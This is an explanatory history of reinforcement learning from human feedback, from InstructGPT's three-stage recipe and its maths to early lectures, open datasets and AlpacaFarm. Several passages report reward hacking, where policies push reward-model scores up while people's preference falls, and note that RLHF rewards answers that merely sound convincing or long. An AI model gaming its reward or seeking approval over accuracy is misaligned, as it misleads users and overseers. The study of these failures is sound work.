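# How reinforcement learning from human feedback became an academic subject after InstructGPT and ChatGPT

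## The method the laboratories published, to November 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and mark which they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and reward, and in RLHF the reward comes indirectly from people's judgements. Developers turned to the method because people can often tell a better summary or a more helpful answer from a worse one, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

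OpenAI brought RLHF to wide notice in 2022. In January it made InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF, the default for customers using its models through its interface (API). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, to a product. ChatGPT followed in November. At the time, RLHF was a method for finishing a product, and few people outside a handful of laboratories had used it on a large language model.

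By autumn 2026, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a university subject. Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), a graduate course of 18 sessions, covers RLHF alongside the statistics of choice and impossibility theorems about voting. Stanford describes it as "One subject, assembled from six fields that rarely talk." UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) covers learning from demonstrations, preferences and feedback. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists InstructGPT as the first of three "canonical training recipes". Most of what academics later taught, rewrote or attacked is some part of that recipe, so this section starts with it.

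### Before InstructGPT

The idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older than large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two research groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In this method, a system learns from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards, and "RLHF" began as a later name for much the same thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip. About an hour of this was enough to teach a backflip. Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang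 and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text, training GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. Annotators preferred summaries from its model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. InstructGPT applied almost the same procedure to whatever customers typed.

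### The annotators and their work

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. This is a different task from following instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, also in French, whereas their model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

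OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates on their agreement with researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, on their written answers to sensitive prompts, and on the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then chose by judgement. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

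Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI limited the prompts to 200 per user and removed personal information. More than 96% of the data was in English. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of customers' requests, while classification and question answering, the tasks academic benchmarks then focused on, made up only about 18%. The annotators also wrote prompts, especially at the start, because customers seldom sent instructions to a model that could not yet follow them.

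| Stage | What annotators supplied | Training prompts by annotators | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

In the demonstration stage, annotators wrote the answer they thought the model should give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The count of 11,295 overstates the variety of this material, because researchers made several training items from one instruction by swapping the examples inside it. The supervised model could already follow instructions to a degree. It was also the starting point for later training and the reference model, the fixed copy from which the final model must not drift too far.

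Annotators then saw between four and nine outputs for each prompt, rated each output from 1 to 7, and ranked them. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore yielded several times as many comparisons. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but OpenAI discarded the ties in training. OpenAI required annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

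Pairs of training annotators made the same choice 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A separate group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates high for such a complex task, and pointed out that the researchers on the summarisation project had agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### From comparisons to scores

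Reinforcement learning needs a number for every output, and annotators had supplied only an order among a few. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

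Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, and ≻ means "preferred to". The score of output y for prompt x is r(x,y). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is the constant 2.718…, turns any number into a probability.

If two outputs have scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first output 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

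They also noticed that the formula makes an annotator's chance of picking the worse output shrink towards zero as the gap grows, whereas people misread or misclick at a steady rate however obvious the answer is. To account for these errors, they assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95% and turns the 73% in the example into 71%. The loss function that OpenAI published for InstructGPT has no such allowance.

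The reward model is a neural network that learns the scores. OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. It then trained the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

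Here θ stands for the network's parameters and r_θ for the scores the network gives with those parameters. D is the set of comparisons, y_w is the output the annotator preferred, and y_l is the other output. 𝔼 means an average over D, and log is the natural logarithm. $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs in a ranking of K outputs, and dividing by it keeps a prompt with nine outputs from outweighing a prompt with four.

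In the example, if the annotator preferred the output with score 1.5, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator preferred the other output, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together and, if annotators keep making such choices, reverses their order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

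When researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (memorised its training data) within a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking repeat the same outputs. Processing each ranking as one unit prevented this.

To test whether its reward models' scores applied to other annotators, OpenAI split its annotators into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop is decent evidence that the scores did not merely reflect individual quirks, but all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

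### Training against the score

In the last stage the annotators drop out. The model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy because it is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 such rounds on its 31,000 prompts. The quantity to maximise was

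$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\big]$$

The policy π_φ^RL has parameters φ and gives output y the probability π_φ^RL(y | x) after prompt x. The reference model π^SFT is the supervised model from the demonstration stage. The first average, taken over prompts and the policy's own answers, is of the score r_θ(x,y) minus the KL penalty. The logarithm measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

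OpenAI used β = 0.02, which lets the policy move fairly far from the reference model. If the policy makes an answer 150 times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm is about 5 and the penalty is 0.1 points of score. A gain of one point would offset a logarithm of 50. Spread evenly over an answer of 100 tokens, that would make each token about 1.65 times as probable as under the reference model.

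Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and holds it near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. To test the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained a range of policies against one early reward model, each with a different β, and had annotators compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising while the annotators' preference fell, until the scores were inversely related to what people liked. Researchers now call this failure reward hacking.

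In the last term of the objective, D_pretrain is the text GPT-3 was first trained on, x is a passage from it, and γ is the term's weight (27.8 in OpenAI's runs). Without this term, training on customers' prompts made the model worse at several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI called this decline an "alignment tax". Mixing in the original training text removed most of it. Raising β did not, and it also lowered the reward considerably.

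Training the largest InstructGPT model took far less computation than training GPT-3. It required 60 petaflop/s-days, plus 4.9 for the supervised model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

### The result against GPT-3

The main finding was that annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3), and still 71% (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, large academic collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, to make two more models for comparison. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to these models in nearly four out of five comparisons.

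The judges were similar to the people whose preferences InstructGPT was trained to satisfy, so the figures show that the training achieved its aim. They are weaker evidence that the aim was right. OpenAI also checked that annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, as did annotators judging answers to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although those prompts should have favoured the older model.

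The gains were uneven on narrower measures. In tasks where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers included information that was not in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's, as one might expect of a model trained to follow instructions. Tests for social bias showed no improvement.

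### Whom the model is aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues gave a section of their paper to the question of whose preferences the model learns. They wrote that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular set of annotators, who were doing a paid job under instructions, and to those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and ruled on the hard cases. Customers influenced the model through the prompts they sent, but what a customer wants may not be good for the customer's own users. For example, a company may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform. The customers also did not represent the public. For most of the project they came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

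To limit costs, only one annotator labelled most of the comparisons for the InstructGPT paper, so the data seldom show where annotators would have disagreed. The paper also questions whether the average preference is the right aim when people disagree. For text that mainly affects a minority group, it suggests that the views of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. It does not claim that OpenAI's annotators, customers or researchers were the right source of preferences, and it describes aligning one system with everyone's preferences at once as impossible. As one possible way forward, it suggests building models that different groups could adapt to their own values, though such models might still affect everyone else.

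Several later academic criticisms of RLHF begin from points that its developers had already conceded in these caveats. In March 2022 OpenAI raised the problem of whose preferences count but offered no method for solving it.

### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI presented the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning. The paper ran to dozens of pages with appendices. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) published a blog post, which said that the training used the same methods as InstructGPT with "slight differences" in how the data was collected. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT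 data, which it had converted to dialogue. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a message at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

OpenAI's post on ChatGPT does not report the number of trainers, how they were selected, the amount of data, the agreement rate or any measured comparison with another model. OpenAI was more open about the model's faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to correct them. The model was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

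So an outsider who wanted to know how ChatGPT worked had to read the InstructGPT paper and assume that the differences were indeed slight. Even that paper did not quite describe the models OpenAI sold. A footnote in the company's January post says that those InstructGPT models were trained on the same human data but with a "slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to publish later. Public detail remained scarce. In a note to early readers of the commercial Manning edition of his textbook, *The RLHF Book*, Lambert writes that he is "consistently shocked" by how little about building such models is public, even the definitions of common algorithms.

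### Six working assumptions

The three stages make sense as a way to produce a better model for people in general only if the six assumptions below hold at least roughly. The method can work even if its makers don't believe all of them, and OpenAI's researchers openly doubted some. Academics later tested each one. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, described the reward model as the core of an approach that "remains poorly understood". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes both that a reward function can represent people's preferences and that preferences adequately represent their values.

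1. A comparison shows what the annotator wants. The loss function reads each choice as evidence of a hidden score. But the InstructGPT annotators were guessing what some unknown customer had meant, and following house rules as they did so. The rules left traces: InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their own instruction to reward epistemic humility.

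2. One reward function can stand for everyone. In r(x,y) there is a place for the prompt and a place for the output, and none for the person judging. Two people with opposite tastes feed the same score.

3. Disagreement is noise. The Bradley–Terry model treats a split vote as chance variation around a common scale, and an agreement rate of 73% cannot show whether that is right. Suppose each annotator picks the better output 84% of the time and slips in the other 16%. Two annotators then agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). Now suppose that nobody slips, but that for every pair 16% of annotators firmly want the other output. Two annotators drawn at random again agree about 73% of the time. To tell these situations apart one must put the same pair to the same people more than once, and for most pairs OpenAI had a single answer from a single person.

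4. Annotators can judge the outputs. OpenAI generally told its annotators to skip items that required expertise they lacked. That protects the data, but it leaves the model without human judgement on exactly those subjects, and an annotator who does not notice an error will not skip it.

5. A reward model and reinforcement learning are both needed. Christiano and colleagues had a practical argument for the reward model: a policy needs far more feedback than people can afford to give directly. InstructGPT did beat the model trained on demonstrations alone, but it had also learned from many more human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their own work, where cost kept them from collecting an equal amount of demonstrations for a fair comparison. Ouyang and colleagues listed simpler ways of using the comparisons as a matter for future research.

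6. A higher score means a better model. The KL penalty is itself an admission that this holds only near the reference model. Even there the score had leanings of its own. When annotators improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, and the largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested in this way preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

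## First lectures, tutorials and open data, December 2022 to late 2023

The first people to teach RLHF after ChatGPT's release taught it mostly to explain what OpenAI had built. They worked from the labs' papers, blog posts and one another's slides. They had little information about ChatGPT itself beyond OpenAI's announcement.

### Explaining ChatGPT to students

Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, lectured on RLHF online on 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The lecture expanded on *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a Hugging Face blog post he had written with three co-authors. The post described the method in three steps: pretraining a language model, training a reward model, and fine-tuning the language model with reinforcement learning. It treated OpenAI's first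 stage, training the model to imitate demonstrations, as optional.

The co-authors compared the published systems and found that few design choices were settled. OpenAI had used a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whereas DeepMind had used 70 billion parameters for each. Nobody had shown which starting model was best or how many of its parameters to freeze, and few papers discussed updating the policy and the reward model in turn. PPO was a fairly old algorithm, and they saw no structural reason another algorithm could not do better.

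Lambert's slides of 9 March 2023 include a short history of the method. It starts with TAMER, a 2008 system in which a person scored an agent's actions as it learned, then covers the work of Christiano and colleagues, followed by OpenAI's work on summarization. It omits the academic work on preference-based reinforcement learning since 2011, although the blog post lists a survey of that work as further reading.

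University courses took up the subject within weeks. Yale NLP (2023), the university's language-processing group, made the InstructGPT paper a main reading in its seminar in February. At Stanford, the PhD student Jesse Mu gave half a lecture to RLHF in CS224N, a course on language processing with deep learning. Mu (2023), in *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also derived something the laboratory papers take for granted: how to train a model on a reward that has no formula. Let p_θ(s) be the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the text s, and R(s) the reward for it. The direction in which to change θ so that the average reward rises is

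$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\theta}[R(s)] = \sum_s R(s)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\theta}\big[R(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s)\big]$$

The second step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p to turn the sum over all possible texts, which is too large to compute, into an average that can be estimated by sampling a few of the model's own outputs. The formula needs only the value of each reward, so the reward can come from a person. In Mu's example, the reward is 1 for any sentence containing the word "cat" and 0 for the rest, so training amounts to ordinary imitation of the model's own sentences that contain "cat". PPO is a more elaborate version of the same update, and Mu left its details to Stanford's course on reinforcement learning.

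Students' questions soon went beyond what OpenAI had published. One asked whether a developer could skip the demonstrations, and Mu did not think OpenAI had tried it. Another asked how the laboratories ran so much sampling in parallel, and Mu was not sure. When a student asked what happens if people disagree about a ranking, Mu hoped that enough data would average out the noise, but called disagreement a limitation of the method. Mu also thought it naive to expect a single number to capture all human preferences.

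Mu warned the class that the slides might look completely different the next time someone taught them. A University of Southern California course was still using them that October, in a deck credited to Yogatama and Mu (2023). Stanford (2026) still follows the same broad outline but adds direct preference optimization and a comparison of human and AI feedback.

Diyi Yang taught the subject on 17 April 2023 in CS329X, Stanford's course on human-centred language processing. Student notes by Storch (2023), *Learning from Human Feedback*, show that all three readings came from OpenAI. In slides also titled *Learning from Human Feedback*, Yang credited Lambert's post and the CS224N slides. Yang also repeated a rumour, which Lambert had shown his audience in March, that OpenAI had spent about ten times as much on annotation for ChatGPT. Both labelled it a rumour. Yang ended by asking who provides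 the feedback, whose values it represents and how culture enters into it, but the slides give no answers.

### Schulman on truthfulness

The same month, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the team behind ChatGPT, gave a Distinguished Lecture on the method's progress and challenges for the computer science department at the University of California, Berkeley. He focused on what reinforcement learning can do that imitation cannot.

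The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported the argument that training a model to imitate human answers can teach it to make things up. Suppose an annotator is asked for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and answers correctly. Imitating that answer teaches the model to recall the title if it learned it in pretraining, but to make things up if it did not. The annotator cannot tell which applies, because they cannot see what the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answer and receives a score, so it can learn when to express uncertainty.

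The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained the argument at greater length and proposed a reward that is very high for a correct answer, fairly low for "I don't know" and strongly negative for a wrong answer. Suppose these rewards are 1, 0 and −3. A model that answers correctly with probability p gets an average reward of p − 3(1 − p), so answering is better than abstaining only if p exceeds 75%. Goldberg added that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so it first needs some demonstrations.

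The argument depends on a scorer who can tell true answers from false ones. A few months earlier, Mu had taught nearly the opposite, that chatbots may invent facts because RLHF rewards answers that seem authoritative. Both accounts can be right, depending on how often annotators catch errors. Schulman conceded that annotators sometimes lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". He told Manke, who interviewed him for the university during the visit, that OpenAI trained its models to produce "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader".

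A reward model trained on rankings also lacks an equivalent of the −3, because the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores measures how reliably annotators choose one answer over the other, not how wrong the worse answer is.

### The ICML tutorial

On 24 July 2023 Lambert and Dmitry Ustalov, of the data-labelling company Toloka, taught a tutorial on RLHF in Hawaii at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic conferences. Lambert explained the models and the algorithm, and Ustalov spent about an hour on how to collect the data. They wrote in their abstract that developers had mostly applied RLHF at a scale of computing and data curation that "limits academic availability". ICML also held a workshop on learning from preferences that year.

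Ustalov later published an account of that hour. He asked who wanted to do reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the whole room, which he put at hundreds of people, raised their hands. When he asked who wanted to annotate the data, five hands stayed up, perhaps ten. This is an anecdote, and nobody counted, but earlier lectures had also given annotation only a small share of their attention. Mu and Yang each explained briefly why comparisons are more reliable than ratings, and Yang added a few slides on interfaces for collecting feedback.

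Ustalov had studied crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting work among many people online, since 2012. He thought the hardest part of labelling was getting annotators to understand a task the way its designer does. He recommended breaking difficult tasks into easier ones, as in Soylent, a 2010 text-editing system in which one group of workers found a faulty passage, another rewrote it and a third voted on the rewrite. For demonstrations, one annotator would write an answer and others, given the same instructions, would judge whether it was good. A majority vote is enough for small datasets. For more than about a thousand answers, he preferred the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which estimates each annotator's error rates along with the most probable correct labels.

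He described three ways to collect preferences. Annotators can score each output separately, but different people use the scale differently. They can rank a whole list, but it is less clear how to train on a ranking. Most studies therefore ask annotators to compare pairs of outputs, then convert the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

Quality control is harder for preferences than for demonstrations. Designers usually check annotators by mixing in "golden tasks", items whose right answer is already known, but a matter of taste has no right answer. Ustalov instead paired a normal output with one from a clearly weaker model to see whether the annotator noticed. This catches inattentive annotators but doesn't help when two attentive annotators want different things. The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that a single correct label exists, so the statistical tools he brought from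 crowdsourcing treat disagreement as error, much as InstructGPT's loss function does.

Two groups at Meta had given conflicting answers about how much data to collect. One got good results from about 1,000 demonstrations and suggested that pretraining had already taught the model nearly everything. The paper on Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, credited the model's writing ability mainly to RLHF. Ustalov's rule of thumb was at least 10,000 prompts for demonstrations and 100,000 human preferences, though he put quality ahead of quantity. He acknowledged that such estimates came from trial and error and listed the theoretical requirement as a subject for future research. He was also unsure whether to train one reward model or combine separate ones for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

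Schulman also spoke at the conference. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), he described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

### Wisconsin in October

By the autumn, teachers could assign academic criticism along with the laboratory papers. Fred Sala lectured on RLHF at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on 17 October 2023 in CS 839, a course on large general-purpose models. He took the explanation of the three stages partly from Lambert's blog post and the case for reinforcement learning from Goldberg. The last third of the lecture covered new material, with a list of problems from a survey published that July and direct preference optimization, an alternative to the whole procedure.

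The outline now included several of the questions Yang had raised in April. Sala asked how to recruit a representative group of annotators, what counts as a good output when the task is hard, and what a universal reward function could mean when people differ. Three of the six items in the bibliography were still informal web posts.

### Why universities could not repeat the work

Nearly all of the computation behind InstructGPT went into pretraining GPT-3, which OpenAI did not release. Universities could start from an open model such as Meta's LLaMA, but Lambert estimated in March 2023 that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. Reinforcement learning also required computation, since the reward model has to score every output the policy generates, and Hugging Face called it prohibitively expensive to fine-tune all the parameters of a model with 10 billion or more.

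OpenAI also kept its comparisons private, and it had gathered most of the prompts from its customers, a source that universities lacked. Lambert observed that the datasets available to academics concentrated on benchmarks.

Researchers also needed annotators. Hugging Face put the usual requirement at about 50,000 labelled comparisons and thought this beyond most academic laboratories. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) bought 10,000 comparisons for $3,000 on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, which suggests a lower barrier, at least for small studies. At that rate, 50,000 would cost $15,000. But they also paid $242 each time they had people evaluate one model, so testing twelve variants would cost nearly as much as their training data. The 30 cents they paid per comparison also did not cover the close supervision that OpenAI had given its contractors.

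Lambert advised academics to study one part of the system at a time. He thought the language models themselves would be the hardest part to research. He found other questions more approachable, such as how to go beyond comparing pairs and whether the method needed reinforcement learning.

### Open comparisons and training libraries

Anthropic had made much of this work possible before ChatGPT existed. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants on crowdworkers' comparisons, and Anthropic released the data. At the end of 2022 it was the only large open set for a general language model, according to Hugging Face. By the time of the ICML tutorial Ustalov could list seven sets, with sizes taken from Meta's paper on Llama 2:

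| Dataset | Comparisons | What people or models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,000 | Chatbot replies |
| Anthropic Harmless | 44,000 | Chatbot replies |
| OpenAI Summarize | 177,000 | Summaries |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 20,000 | Answers researched on the web |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,000 | Answers by the site's users |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 75,000 | Comments by Reddit users |
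| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,000 | Machine-written answers |

The total is about 1.5 million, but more than two thirds comes from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers that other users wrote. Those votes are weak evidence of how people judge a chatbot. Reported dataset sizes also vary between sources. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives 44,000 comparisons for Anthropic's helpfulness data and 385,563 items for Stanford's set, so studies that name the same dataset may have used different data.

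A released dataset also does not change, whereas Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback and reported that this improved both the data and the models. An academic who downloads the comparisons gets judgements of Anthropic's old models and cannot ask the same people to judge a new one.

OpenAI published the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019. By December 2022, three newer libraries were available: Hugging Face's TRL, which fine-tunes models with PPO; TRLX, an extension of TRL that could handle models of about 33 billion parameters; and RL4LMs, which offered a choice of algorithms and had been tested in about 2,000 experiments.

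### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Researchers who wanted to know whether people liked the results of a new method still needed new judgments, which code and old comparisons could not provide. In May 2023, Dubois and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, proposed simulating these judgments by having OpenAI's language models compare pairs of outputs. A single prompt to GPT-4 agreed with people quite well but was too consistent, so they built a pool of 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the wording, the examples and the number of items per request. For training data, they also reversed 25% of the choices at random.

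The reversals add noise without changing which output wins on average. If the pool would have chosen an output 80% of the time, it now chooses it 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). Any figure above 50% stays above 50%.

A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6 for training or $12 for evaluation, while a thousand from crowdworkers cost $300. The pool of simulated annotators used for evaluation agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with that vote 66% of the time.

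The more important test was whether simulated comparisons would lead researchers to the same conclusions as human ones. Dubois and colleagues trained versions of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters by several methods, once on simulated and once on human comparisons. They ranked the resulting models by how often annotators preferred their answers to those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes outside models such as GPT-4, which are easy to place. Without them, the correlation was 0.94, based on only a handful of methods. PPO came first among the training methods in both rankings.

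The noise turned out to matter. Training on human comparisons eventually led to reward hacking, as it had in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, and the noisy pool reproduced this. The single GPT-4 prompt did not, and a researcher relying on it would have concluded that one can optimise for much longer than is really the case. Yet for making a model that people like, the prompt was the better teacher:

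| Source of comparisons for PPO | How often people preferred the result |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

So the pool is useful for choosing between methods, after which one should collect human data for the chosen method.

Dubois and colleagues tested only simple instructions, with no conversation, and every model they trained started from LLaMA 7B. Their human judgments came from a narrow group, the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. Both the people and the simulated annotators favoured long answers. The people even gave the small PPO model a slightly higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%, probably because the researchers had asked ChatGPT for short replies.

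AlpacaFarm simulates much of human disagreement by randomly reversing preferences. Researchers can use it to test how well a training method works with noisy preferences, but not to learn whether real disagreement is noise or whose preferences a model should follow.

### Open data and tools since 2024

Tools have improved more clearly than human data. In *RLHF learning resources in 2024* (2024), a list in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert noted that many of TRL's examples could run on a single graphics processor, while TRLX was hardly supported any longer. He singled out one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, whose judgements come from GPT-4. Language models, previously used in place of annotators in experiments, were now supplying the training data itself.

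In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance* that the infrastructure for the new wave of reinforcement learning was "way better" than it had been for RLHF. Much of that wave used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the annotator with an automatic check of the answer, so better software did not lead to more open data on human preferences. Stanford's 2026 lecture treats the choice between human and AI feedback as a separate topic.

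## How preference-learning researchers redefined the method in 2023

Four days after Lambert and Ustalov's tutorial, the same conference in Hawaii hosted a workshop whose organisers had a different account of RLHF. They came from preference learning, the study of how to infer what people want, or which option is best, from comparisons and rankings. They saw the academic work that Lambert's history had omitted as the main subject and RLHF as a recent application of it.

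### The workshop in Hawaii

"The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning" took place on 28 July 2023. Only one of its five organisers, Viktor Bengs of LMU Munich, worked at a university. Robert Busa-Fekete and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh were at Google Research, Branislav Kveton at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and Aadirupa Saha at Apple, so the group differed from the laboratories behind RLHF more in its research tradition than in its employers. In *CALL FOR PAPER*, an announcement to a machine-learning mailing list, Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2023) granted that recent advances such as fine-tuning language models had captured the imagination, but wrote that the core ideas "have been percolating through our communities for a long time".

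They listed 18 such fields. Some deal with products and customers: recommender systems, marketing, search engines, and the branch of econometrics concerned with which goods a shop should offer. Others include robotics, control theory, game theory, fairness, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The list also includes bandits, problems named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Natural language processing, the field that ChatGPT had just upended, is missing. The nearest entry is "learning from human and AI feedback", which does not appear in the shorter list on the workshop's home page.

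The home page of ICML's 2023 workshop *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning* describes the training of language models to follow instructions as a "recent success story" that showed the "dormant potential" of preference feedback. It lists image generation, robotics, games and healthcare as other promising areas. The organisers wanted to bring the scattered preference-learning communities together and connect their theory with real systems.

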